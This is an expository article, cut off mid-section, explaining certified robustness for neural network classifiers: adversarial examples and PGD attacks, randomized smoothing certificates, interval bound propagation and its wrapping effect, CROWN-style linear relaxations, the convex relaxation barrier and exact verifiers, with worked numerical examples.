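# Certified robustness of neural networks without randomized smoothing: interval bound propagation and related methods

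## What is a robustness certificate, and how does randomized smoothing give one?

Certified robustness is the study of methods for proving that a machine-learning model's prediction stays the same when someone alters its input slightly. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that computes a score for each possible class of an input, such as an image, and predicts the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one particular input, that every altered version within a stated set receives the same prediction. Some methods construct this proof from the network's weights. Interval bound propagation, for example, bounds the values that each unit of the network can take. Randomized smoothing, the best-known alternative, runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and draws a statistical conclusion from the predictions.

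### Adversarial examples

The field began when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that an imperceptible change to a test image can alter a network's prediction. The paper called these modified inputs "adversarial examples".

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A network receives an image as a list of numbers, about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight of size 0.01, and an attacker may change each number by 0.007. If the attacker gives each change the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. Ordinary noise therefore seldom produces an adversarial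 example, while a deliberate search finds one easily. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, one such move made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label a panda as a gibbon.

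Newer models still have this weakness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that images altered using publicly available models and decade-old techniques can mislead commercial vision-language models, even when the attacker has no access to those models' weights.

### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the subject. It repeats the gradient-sign step many times:

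x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + a · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct class y. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, a is a small step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest allowed input whenever a step goes too far. Developers also use PGD as a defence in adversarial training, where they run it on the training images and train the network to classify the results correctly.

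PGD searches for adversarial examples, so when it fails, either none exists or the search missed one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This gave them some reason to think that PGD was finding points close to the worst case. But they granted that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, and that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst one.

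Later work showed that the second explanation was often the right one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for instance by passing the image through a step that has no derivative. Adversarial examples still existed, but PGD couldn't find them without a useful gradient. With repaired gradients, the team broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training in Mądry's form held up, so a defence without a proof can be good, but nobody can tell that from the attacks it has survived.

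Better testing did not settle the matter either. By 2020, researchers who proposed new defences nearly always tested them with adaptive attacks, which they designed against their own defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen such defences they took from leading conferences, mostly with simpler attacks than the inventors had tried. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that later analysis had shown over thirty published defences to be ineffective. In the conference version of that paper, a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real-world defences on their own, so part of the work no longer needs an expert. Athalye and his co-authors pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

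### The certification problem

A proof requires an exact statement of what the attacker may do. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the changed versions of the input x that the guarantee must cover. For images, this set is usually a ball containing every input within a radius ε of x, with distance measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, so an ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 ball lets the attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 grey levels in one pixel, about 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or about 8 levels in each of 1,000.

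The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival, and the prediction holds while the margin stays positive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state certification in the form that most of the field uses, as a minimisation:

minimise, over all x′ in B(x), the margin f_y(x′) − max_(j≠y) f_j(x′)

where f_j is the network's score for class j. If the minimum is positive, no allowed change alters the prediction.

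PGD gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the true minimum can't exceed the margin of any input PGD tries. A verifier, which is a program that looks for a proof, computes a lower bound. If the smallest margin PGD finds is 1.2 and the verifier's bound is −0.4, the true minimum lies between them and could be negative, so we don't know whether the network is robust at the original input. A lower bound of +0.1 would certify that it is.

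A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed change can alter, which here means that its lower bound never exceeds the true minimum. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A certificate guarantees nothing without soundness, but completeness can require a great deal of computation. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and every known algorithm can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most practical verifiers are therefore sound but incomplete, so an input they fail to certify may still be safe.

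Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that are both classified correctly and certified at a given radius. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, the PGD attack fails on 620 of those, and a verifier certifies 500. The share of images on which the model is both correct and robust at that radius is then between 50% and 62%. A better attack could narrow this range by lowering the upper bound, as could a better verifier by raising the lower bound.

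Outside a labelled test set, a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified ball. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) adds that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is certified everywhere. The paper also notes that an input an attacker has already altered can be certified, so the certificate does not reveal whether an attack took place.

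That objection is strongest when nothing limits the attacker. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explain what the certificate still guarantees when there is a limit. The defender sees only the received input, which may have been altered, and certifies a ball around it. If the attacker moved the original input by no more than the certified radius, the original lies inside the ball, so the model would have given it the same answer. This works for norms because distance is the same in both directions. Text needs more care, because if the attacker can only insert words, the defender has to check deletions.

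### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the minimisation by changing the classifier. It takes any base classifier f and builds a new one, g, which returns the class that f most often predicts when Gaussian noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Every number in the input receives its own random disturbance with standard deviation σ, the noise level. Earlier authors had proved guarantees for this construction, but loose ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. If f returns the winning class with probability p > ½ on noisy copies of x, then g gives the same prediction everywhere within the ℓ2 radius

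R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The radius is therefore zero when p = 0.5 and grows as p increases. If an upper bound q on the runner-up's probability is also available, the radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p) when q = 1 − p.

When an attacker shifts the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also shifts by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies that f assigns to each class cannot change much. The proof bounds this change by finding the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops furthest has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share in the shifted cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where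 ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other such classifier, including the real network, keeps at least this share.

The same argument shows that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f than its votes, because for any longer shift, some classifier with the same vote share would change its answer.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first run 100 noisy copies of the input through the network to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies, count the votes for that class, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p. This standard statistical bound exceeds the true p with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula in place of p, and otherwise the procedure abstains.

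Take σ = 0.5. If the true share were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Sampling gives somewhat less:

| Noisy copies | Votes for the winning class | Lower bound on the true share (α = 0.001) | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

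Taking a hundred times more samples adds little to the certified radius when the noisy copies get different labels from f. When every copy gets the same label, the number of samples limits the radius, so 100,000 copies could not certify more than about 3.8σ even if f gave the same answer on every possible input.

### What smoothing offers and what it costs

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, which can have any architecture and size. Computing the certificate requires only f's predictions, so even a model behind a commercial interface can be certified. In 2019 this made smoothing the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

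The guarantee applies only to g, however, not to f. Developers who want it have to deploy the vote, whose accuracy depends on how well f classifies noisy images. Ordinary training doesn't include such images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without noise training, so although smoothing can be applied to any model, in practice it needs one that can handle the noise. A larger noise level σ allows larger radii but destroys more of the image.

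Certification also takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that rate, a full test of 50,000 images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few votes the procedure abstained on 12% of images. Some recent work uses only about 2,000 copies per input. To reduce computation further, Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote share in one pass, while Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a calibrated test that takes less computation. Both methods give a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many inputs rather than for each one.

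The certificate is also probabilistic. With α = 0.001, the procedure has up to a one in a thousand chance of certifying a radius that is too large. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this risk rules out smoothing where security must be absolute, and that a lower error rate would take many more samples. The first objection holds, because no number of samples brings α to zero. The second seems overstated. For a unanimous vote, the lower bound is α^(1/n), where n is the number of copies, so doubling n is enough to cut α from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius.

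Finally, the guarantee is in the ℓ2 norm. It can be converted to ℓ∞, but for an image of 150,000 numbers, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of only about a third of one grey level per pixel.

Deterministic methods calculate with the network's weights instead of treating the network as a black box. Bound propagation and the tighter linear relaxations compute a lower bound on the margin, while exact verifiers split the problem into cases until they can determine whether the prediction is robust. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit by construction how much a change in the input can change the scores. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks them with smoothing as the strongest methods for the ℓ2 norm.

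## How does interval bound propagation prove that a prediction cannot change?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) runs a network's calculation on intervals instead of single numbers. Each pixel starts as an interval containing all the values the attacker may give it. IBP then works through the network layer by layer, computing for each neuron an interval that contains every value the neuron could take. The final calculation gives a lower bound on the margin, and a positive bound certifies the prediction.

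### From interval arithmetic to neural networks

The mathematician Ramon Moore set out interval arithmetic in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, long before it was used on neural networks. Its main use has been to track rounding and measurement errors in long computations. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Subtraction pairs each end of the first interval with the opposite end of the second, so [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [−4, −1]. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, so −2 × [1, 2] = [−4, −2]. An image classifier mostly multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so these rules cover nearly all of its computation.

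IBP is a simple case of abstract interpretation, a framework for proving facts about a program without running it on every input. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain how the framework applies to neural networks in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. The designer of a verifier chooses a type of shape to enclose the possible values and, for each operation, a rule that produces a new shape enclosing every possible result. Shapes that fit the true set closely generally take more computation. IBP uses boxes, which have one interval for each neuron and require very little computation.

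*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) brought abstract interpretation into the training of networks. According to *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), it was the first work to train a certifiably robust network with interval bounds. Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made the method more effective and applied it to much larger networks. Most later work starts from this version.

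### The rules for one layer

It helps to describe an interval by its centre μ and radius r, so that it runs from μ − r to μ + r. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x, the first box has centre x and radius ε for every pixel. This box is exactly the ball, so it adds no inputs that the attacker can't reach. A box that covers an ℓ2 ball adds many such inputs, because the ball is round.

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Take one neuron in this layer, with weights w₁ to wₙ. If input i moves away from its centre by δᵢ, the neuron's value moves by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each δᵢ can be anything from −rᵢ to rᵢ, so the sum is largest, as in the fast gradient sign attack, when every δᵢ has full size and the same sign as its weight. It then equals |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ. For the whole layer, the rule is

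new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Suppose a neuron computes 3a − 2b + 1, with a in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3]. The centres are 1 and 2 and both radii are 1, so the new centre is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and the new radius is 3 + 2 = 5. The neuron's value lies in [−5, 5], and both ends are attainable. Convolutions, the filters that most image networks slide across a picture, are affine too and follow the same rule.

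Activation functions such as ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh never fall as their input rises. The smallest output therefore comes from the smallest input and the largest from the largest, so the rule applies the function h to both ends:

[l, u] becomes [h(l), h(u)]

Suppose the input to a ReLU lies in [l, u]. If u is zero or less, the output is always zero. If l is zero or more, the interval passes through unchanged. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and its output interval is [0, u]. For a function that both rises and falls, the endpoints may not give the bounds, because the function may reach its minimum or maximum inside the interval. For example, the square of a number in [−1, 2] is smallest at 0.

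Each rule gives an interval that contains every possible output, provided its input intervals contain every possible input. The first box contains the whole perturbation set, so by induction each later box contains every value its layer can take on that set. IBP is therefore sound, at least in exact arithmetic.

### Bounding the margin

The simplest final step is to subtract the upper bound on each rival class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score. This is sound, but the result can be looser than necessary because both scores are computed from the same neurons, and the values that minimize the correct class's score may not maximize the rival's.

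Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss by merging the last layer with the subtraction. If z is the output of the last hidden layer, the score of class y is w_y · z + b_y, where w_y is that class's row of weights. The lead of class y over class j is then

f_y − f_j = (w_y − w_j) · z + (b_y − b_j)

which is itself an affine function of z. With μ and r now the centre and radius of z, the affine rule gives the lower bound

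(w_y − w_j) · μ + (b_y − b_j) − |w_y − w_j| · r

IBP computes one such bound for each rival class, and the smallest is its lower bound on the margin.

Suppose two hidden neurons each have radius 1, with weights (3, 1) for the correct class and (2, 1) for a rival, and the correct class leads by 3 at the centre of the box. Bounding the scores separately allows the correct score to fall by 4 and the rival's to rise by 3, so the lower bound on the lead is 3 − 4 − 3 = −4. Merging first leaves a difference in weights of (1, 0), which raises the bound to 3 − 1 = 2. Because this bound is positive, the prediction is certified against that rival, with no change to the network. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues, merging gave a small but consistent improvement, especially in networks of limited capacity.

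IBP is fast because the affine rule needs only one matrix multiplication for the centres and one for the radii. A certificate therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary predictions), whereas Cohen and colleagues' smoothing procedure needed 100,000. Gowal and colleagues also timed one round of training on a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, training with IBP bounds took 3.5, and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5.

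### A true statement that IBP can't prove

A network with two inputs is enough to show the method failing. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

margin = 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The last layer already includes the subtraction of one class score from the other. Both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The weights into z₁ and z₂ all have absolute value 1, so z₁ and z₂ each have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2.

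| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| z₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| ReLU(z₁) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(z₂) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| Margin | [−1.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

IBP's lower bound on the margin is −1.5, so IBP cannot prove that the prediction is safe, even though it is. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, their sum is 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, it is at most 2. The two ReLU outputs therefore never add up to more than 2, and the margin never falls below 0.5.

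Every interval for a single neuron in the table is exact. The error enters only when the last step combines two of them.

The proof would succeed with a smaller perturbation set. If each input can change by at most ε, IBP's lower bound is 2.5 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 2.5 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify any radius below 0.625, half the true limit of 1.25.

### Shared inputs and rotated boxes

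A value of −1.5 would require z₁ and z₂ to both equal 2. But z₁ is 2 only when x₂ = 1, and z₂ is 2 only when x₂ = −1. IBP keeps a separate range for each neuron and does not record that both depend on the same inputs, so its bounds allow both neurons to equal 2 at once.

This is the dependency problem of interval arithmetic. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) illustrates it with x − x, which is always zero, although interval subtraction gives [−1, 1] when x lies in [0, 1]. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly larger example, adding 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z with x, y and z all in [−1, 1]. The sum simplifies to 2 + z, which lies in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic bounds the two expressions separately and gives [−5, 9].

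Numerical analysts call the geometric form of this loss the wrapping effect. The example network's possible inputs form a square in the plane. The first layer rotates this square by 45 degrees and enlarges it, so the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The smallest upright box around the diamond has twice its area. Half of the box therefore consists of pairs that no possible input can produce, including the corner (2, 2) that produced the bound of −1.5.

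Wrapping gets worse with each layer, because each layer starts from the whole box, including the unreachable parts. Suppose the example network applied its first layer again, with no ReLU in between. The outputs would be z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, which both stay within ±2, but IBP would compute bounds of ±4.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, put this into a formula for networks made only of linear layers W₁ to W_L. If every input has radius ε, the output radii are

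exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with that value in every position. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, as x₂ does in z₁ + z₂. IBP takes absolute values first, which rules out any cancellation. The two agree when there was nothing to cancel, for instance when all the weights are positive.

The gap between the IBP box and the true range of values can grow without limit. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, adapt an example of Moore's in which a pair of numbers is updated repeatedly. Each update rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a disturbance proportional to ε. The shrinking keeps the pair within about 4.7ε of zero, but the IBP box grows by a factor of about 1.2 at each step. After 50 steps its radius is over 20,000ε.

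### Growth with depth

The radius grows much faster in image networks, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. For example, a layer might have 400 inputs and weights of an ordinary size, all +1/20 or −1/20. If the signs are random, inputs of size 1 mostly cancel, and the outputs are typically also of size about 1. But the radius rule adds up absolute values, so a radius of r becomes 400 × 1/20 × r, or 20r. Three such layers could multiply the radius by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000.

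In a single layer, an attacker who controlled all 400 inputs independently could achieve the factor of 20. But the second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can't choose independently. Krukowski and colleagues calculate how much this matters for layers that are random rotations, which leave every Euclidean length unchanged. After one rotation of n inputs, the box containing the outputs must be about 0.8√n times as wide as the original. Several rotations amount to a single rotation, so the true factor stays at about 0.8√n however many there are, while IBP multiplies the width by that factor at every layer. With n = 400 and three layers, the true factor is about 16 and IBP's is about 4,000.

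ReLU units slow this growth. If a neuron's interval is [−r, r] before the activation, it is [0, r] afterwards, which is half as wide. Shi and colleagues show that in a network with random starting weights, ReLU halves interval widths on average. The expected growth per layer is then n/2 times the average size of a weight. In the layer with 400 inputs, intervals grow 10-fold instead of 20-fold, and over three such layers they grow 1,000-fold. A change of one grey level per pixel, or 1/255, would still grow to a radius of about 4, in a network whose typical signals are no larger than 1. For one layer of a real network, with 32,768 inputs and a widely used choice of starting weights, Shi and colleagues calculated a growth factor of 45.

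Training does not make IBP's intervals tight unless it is designed to. Mao and colleagues divide the width of the best possible box by the width of the IBP box, which would give 1 if IBP lost no precision. They adversarially trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using PGD attacks of up to two grey levels. The ratio was 0.001, so for very small perturbations IBP's intervals were about a thousand times too wide.

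IBP therefore gives little information about an ordinarily trained network, because its lower bound will usually be far below zero at any radius of practical interest, whether or not an adversarial example exists. Other verifiers get better bounds from the same network by tracking how its neurons depend on the inputs. The alternative is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best current methods for doing this still use IBP.

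## How are tighter bounds and exact answers obtained?

IBP stores a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, but not how the neuron's value depends on the input. Linear relaxation stores two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds the neuron's value and one that never falls below it. When a later layer combines neurons, these functions add up, and terms in the same input can cancel. If the bound is still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately until it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

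### The triangle around a ReLU

Affine layers and stable ReLUs cause no difficulty, because they are already linear. For an unstable neuron, whose input z runs from a negative l to a positive u, the output a follows a bent line, flat from l to 0 and then rising to u. The tightest convex region around this bent line is a triangle with three sides:

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper side joins the two ends of the bent line, (l, 0) and (u, u). For l = −2 and u = 2, it gives the bound a ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1.

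With a triangle for every unstable neuron, finding the smallest possible margin becomes a linear program (LP), which minimizes a linear function under linear inequalities. Standard solvers find its minimum exactly, but they are slow on large networks and make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs).

A faster method replaces the two lower sides with one line, a ≥ αz, which never rises above the ReLU for any slope α between 0 and 1. This leaves one upper and one lower line per neuron, so a verifier can compute the bound with matrix multiplications alone.

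### Substituting back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the best-known version, CROWN. DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, works in much the same way. Both start at the margin and move backwards:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its lines, the lower line if its coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. The new expression can't exceed the margin.
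3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the input x remains.

The result has the form margin ≥ A·x + c. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of the right-hand side is A·x₀ + c − ε(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|). For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of A replaces the sum of absolute values, so the verifier does not need to enclose the ball in a box.

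In the two-input example from the previous section, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get the upper line:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which does not happen in IBP. Since x₁ is at most 1, the bound is −0.5, which is tighter than IBP's −1.5 but still negative, so it does not certify robustness. For a general radius ε the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, so this method certifies radii up to about 0.83, compared with 0.625 for IBP and a true limit of 1.25.

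The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first bounds every hidden neuron, layer by layer, as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons, this takes on the order of m²n³ operations, while an ordinary prediction takes about mn². Even so, in Zhang et al.'s experiments, CROWN bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also covers smooth activations such as tanh, using tangents and chords as the bounding lines. Attention layers in text models need further rules because they multiply variables together.

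### Choosing the slopes

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN sets the lower line's slope α to 1 when u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, though both are less than one grey level per pixel.

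The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound, because the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. With z₁ in [−2, 2] as before, the minimum of ReLU(z₁) − z₁ is 0. Setting α = 1 gives exactly this bound, while α = 0 gives only −2. For ReLU(z₁) + z₁, the minimum is −2, which α = 0 gives exactly, while α = 1 gives −4.

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat the slopes of the linear lower bounds on ReLUs as adjustable parameters and improve them by gradient ascent on the network's output bound, a method called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop the search at any time without risking a false certificate.

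When l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP with full triangles. In practice, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than this LP because optimizing the slopes in early layers also narrows the intervals and triangles of later neurons, whereas the LP takes those intervals as given. According to Xu et al., one round of bounding is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving an LP.

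In the two-input example, optimising the slopes changes nothing, because the calculation uses only upper lines.

### Zonotopes

Zonotopes also keep track of shared inputs. They describe each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, which lie between −1 and 1 and can be shared by several neurons. If e₁ and e₂ are the example's inputs, then z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Together these describe exactly the diamond that IBP enclosed in a larger square. At an unstable ReLU, the usual rule bounds the output between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new noise term to cover the gap between them. In the example, ReLU(z₁) becomes z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2, and the margin bound is again −0.5.

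A zonotope verifier moves forward through the network once, but each unstable neuron adds a noise term that the verifier must track through every later layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, note that CROWN and DeepPoly get better results because their upper and lower lines needn't be parallel. CORA and PyRAT, two of the verifiers in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still rely on zonotopes.

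### The single-neuron barrier

Solving the full LP for the example also gives −0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, z₁, z₂ and their true outputs all equal 1. But each triangle allows an output of 1.5, so together they allow 3, and the margin can fall to −0.5. The intervals for z₁ and z₂ are already exact, so l and u cannot be tightened to improve this bound.

Salman and his co-authors proved that this limit applies to verifiers that enclose each activation separately, using only the interval of its own input. None of these can give tighter bounds than the LP with the tightest convex region around each activation, which for ReLU is the triangle. Some verifiers had tried to avoid this limit by working with the dual, a companion problem whose solutions give lower bounds on the original, but for common activations the best dual bound is the same as the LP's.

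The team measured the limit in practice by solving LPs for the hidden neurons as well as the margin, which took over 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for two networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, on MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The exact verifier was limited to an hour per image.

| Share of test images | Adversarially trained network | Network trained with relaxation bounds |
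|---|---|---|
| PGD finds an error | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Exact verifier finds an error | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Exact verifier can't rule out an error | 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Best triangle relaxation can't rule out an error | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Fast relaxation can't rule out an error | 71.3% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact verifier certified at least 27% of the test images that the best triangle relaxation could not. For the other network, the difference was under 3%. The barrier therefore matters most for networks trained without regard to the verifier.

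### Constraints that link neurons

The triangles fail in the example because they treat ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) separately. The verifier could add a constraint on both:

ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2

This holds for every allowed input and raises the bound to 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, the exact minimum. Useful constraints are hard to find in a real network because the number of possible groups of neurons is enormous and each added inequality makes the problem larger.

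Cutting planes, which come from integer programming, are inequalities of this kind. They remove part of the relaxed region without removing any point that the network can reach. The methods GCP-CROWN and BICCOS build them into bound propagation. In tests reported in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), adding BICCOS to a verifier raised the number of properties it proved on one benchmark from 20 to 25, out of at most 29 that were provable.

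*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier without linking neurons. Its relaxation encloses each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, so it can use the individual inputs as well as their sum. In the example, x₁ ≤ 1 implies that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. The right-hand sides add to 2, so the margin bound is again 0.5. In the paper's experiments, its fast algorithm outperformed the best possible triangle relaxation.

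Semidefinite relaxation starts from an exact description of a ReLU with input z and output a, given by the constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. It replaces the products of variables in the last constraint with entries of a matrix, and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix also has entries for pairs of different neurons, so the bound can account for how they interact. The bound is often very tight, though for a layer with a single neuron the triangle relaxation can be tighter.

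The matrix in a semidefinite verifier grows with the square of the number of neurons, which makes the method computationally demanding. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a semidefinite verifier with their own, which splits the problem into cases and stops early. Their verifier certified more images in about a thousandth of the time.

### Exact answers from logic and integer programming

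An exact verifier for a ReLU network has to fix each unstable neuron as on or off. Once it has fixed them all, the network is linear and an LP gives the exact answer.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and co-authors published in 2017, treats verification as a problem in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which means finding values that satisfy a logical combination of numerical constraints. It checks whether some allowed input makes the margin zero or negative. Reluplex works on the linear constraints first, repairs any ReLU whose input and output don't match, and splits that ReLU into two cases if repairs keep failing. Zhang and co-authors noted that Reluplex could take several hours on a network with only 300 neurons. When NeuralSAT, a current SMT-style verifier, finds that a combination of on and off ReLU settings is impossible, it records a rule that excludes the same combination elsewhere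 in the search.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) gives each unstable neuron a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

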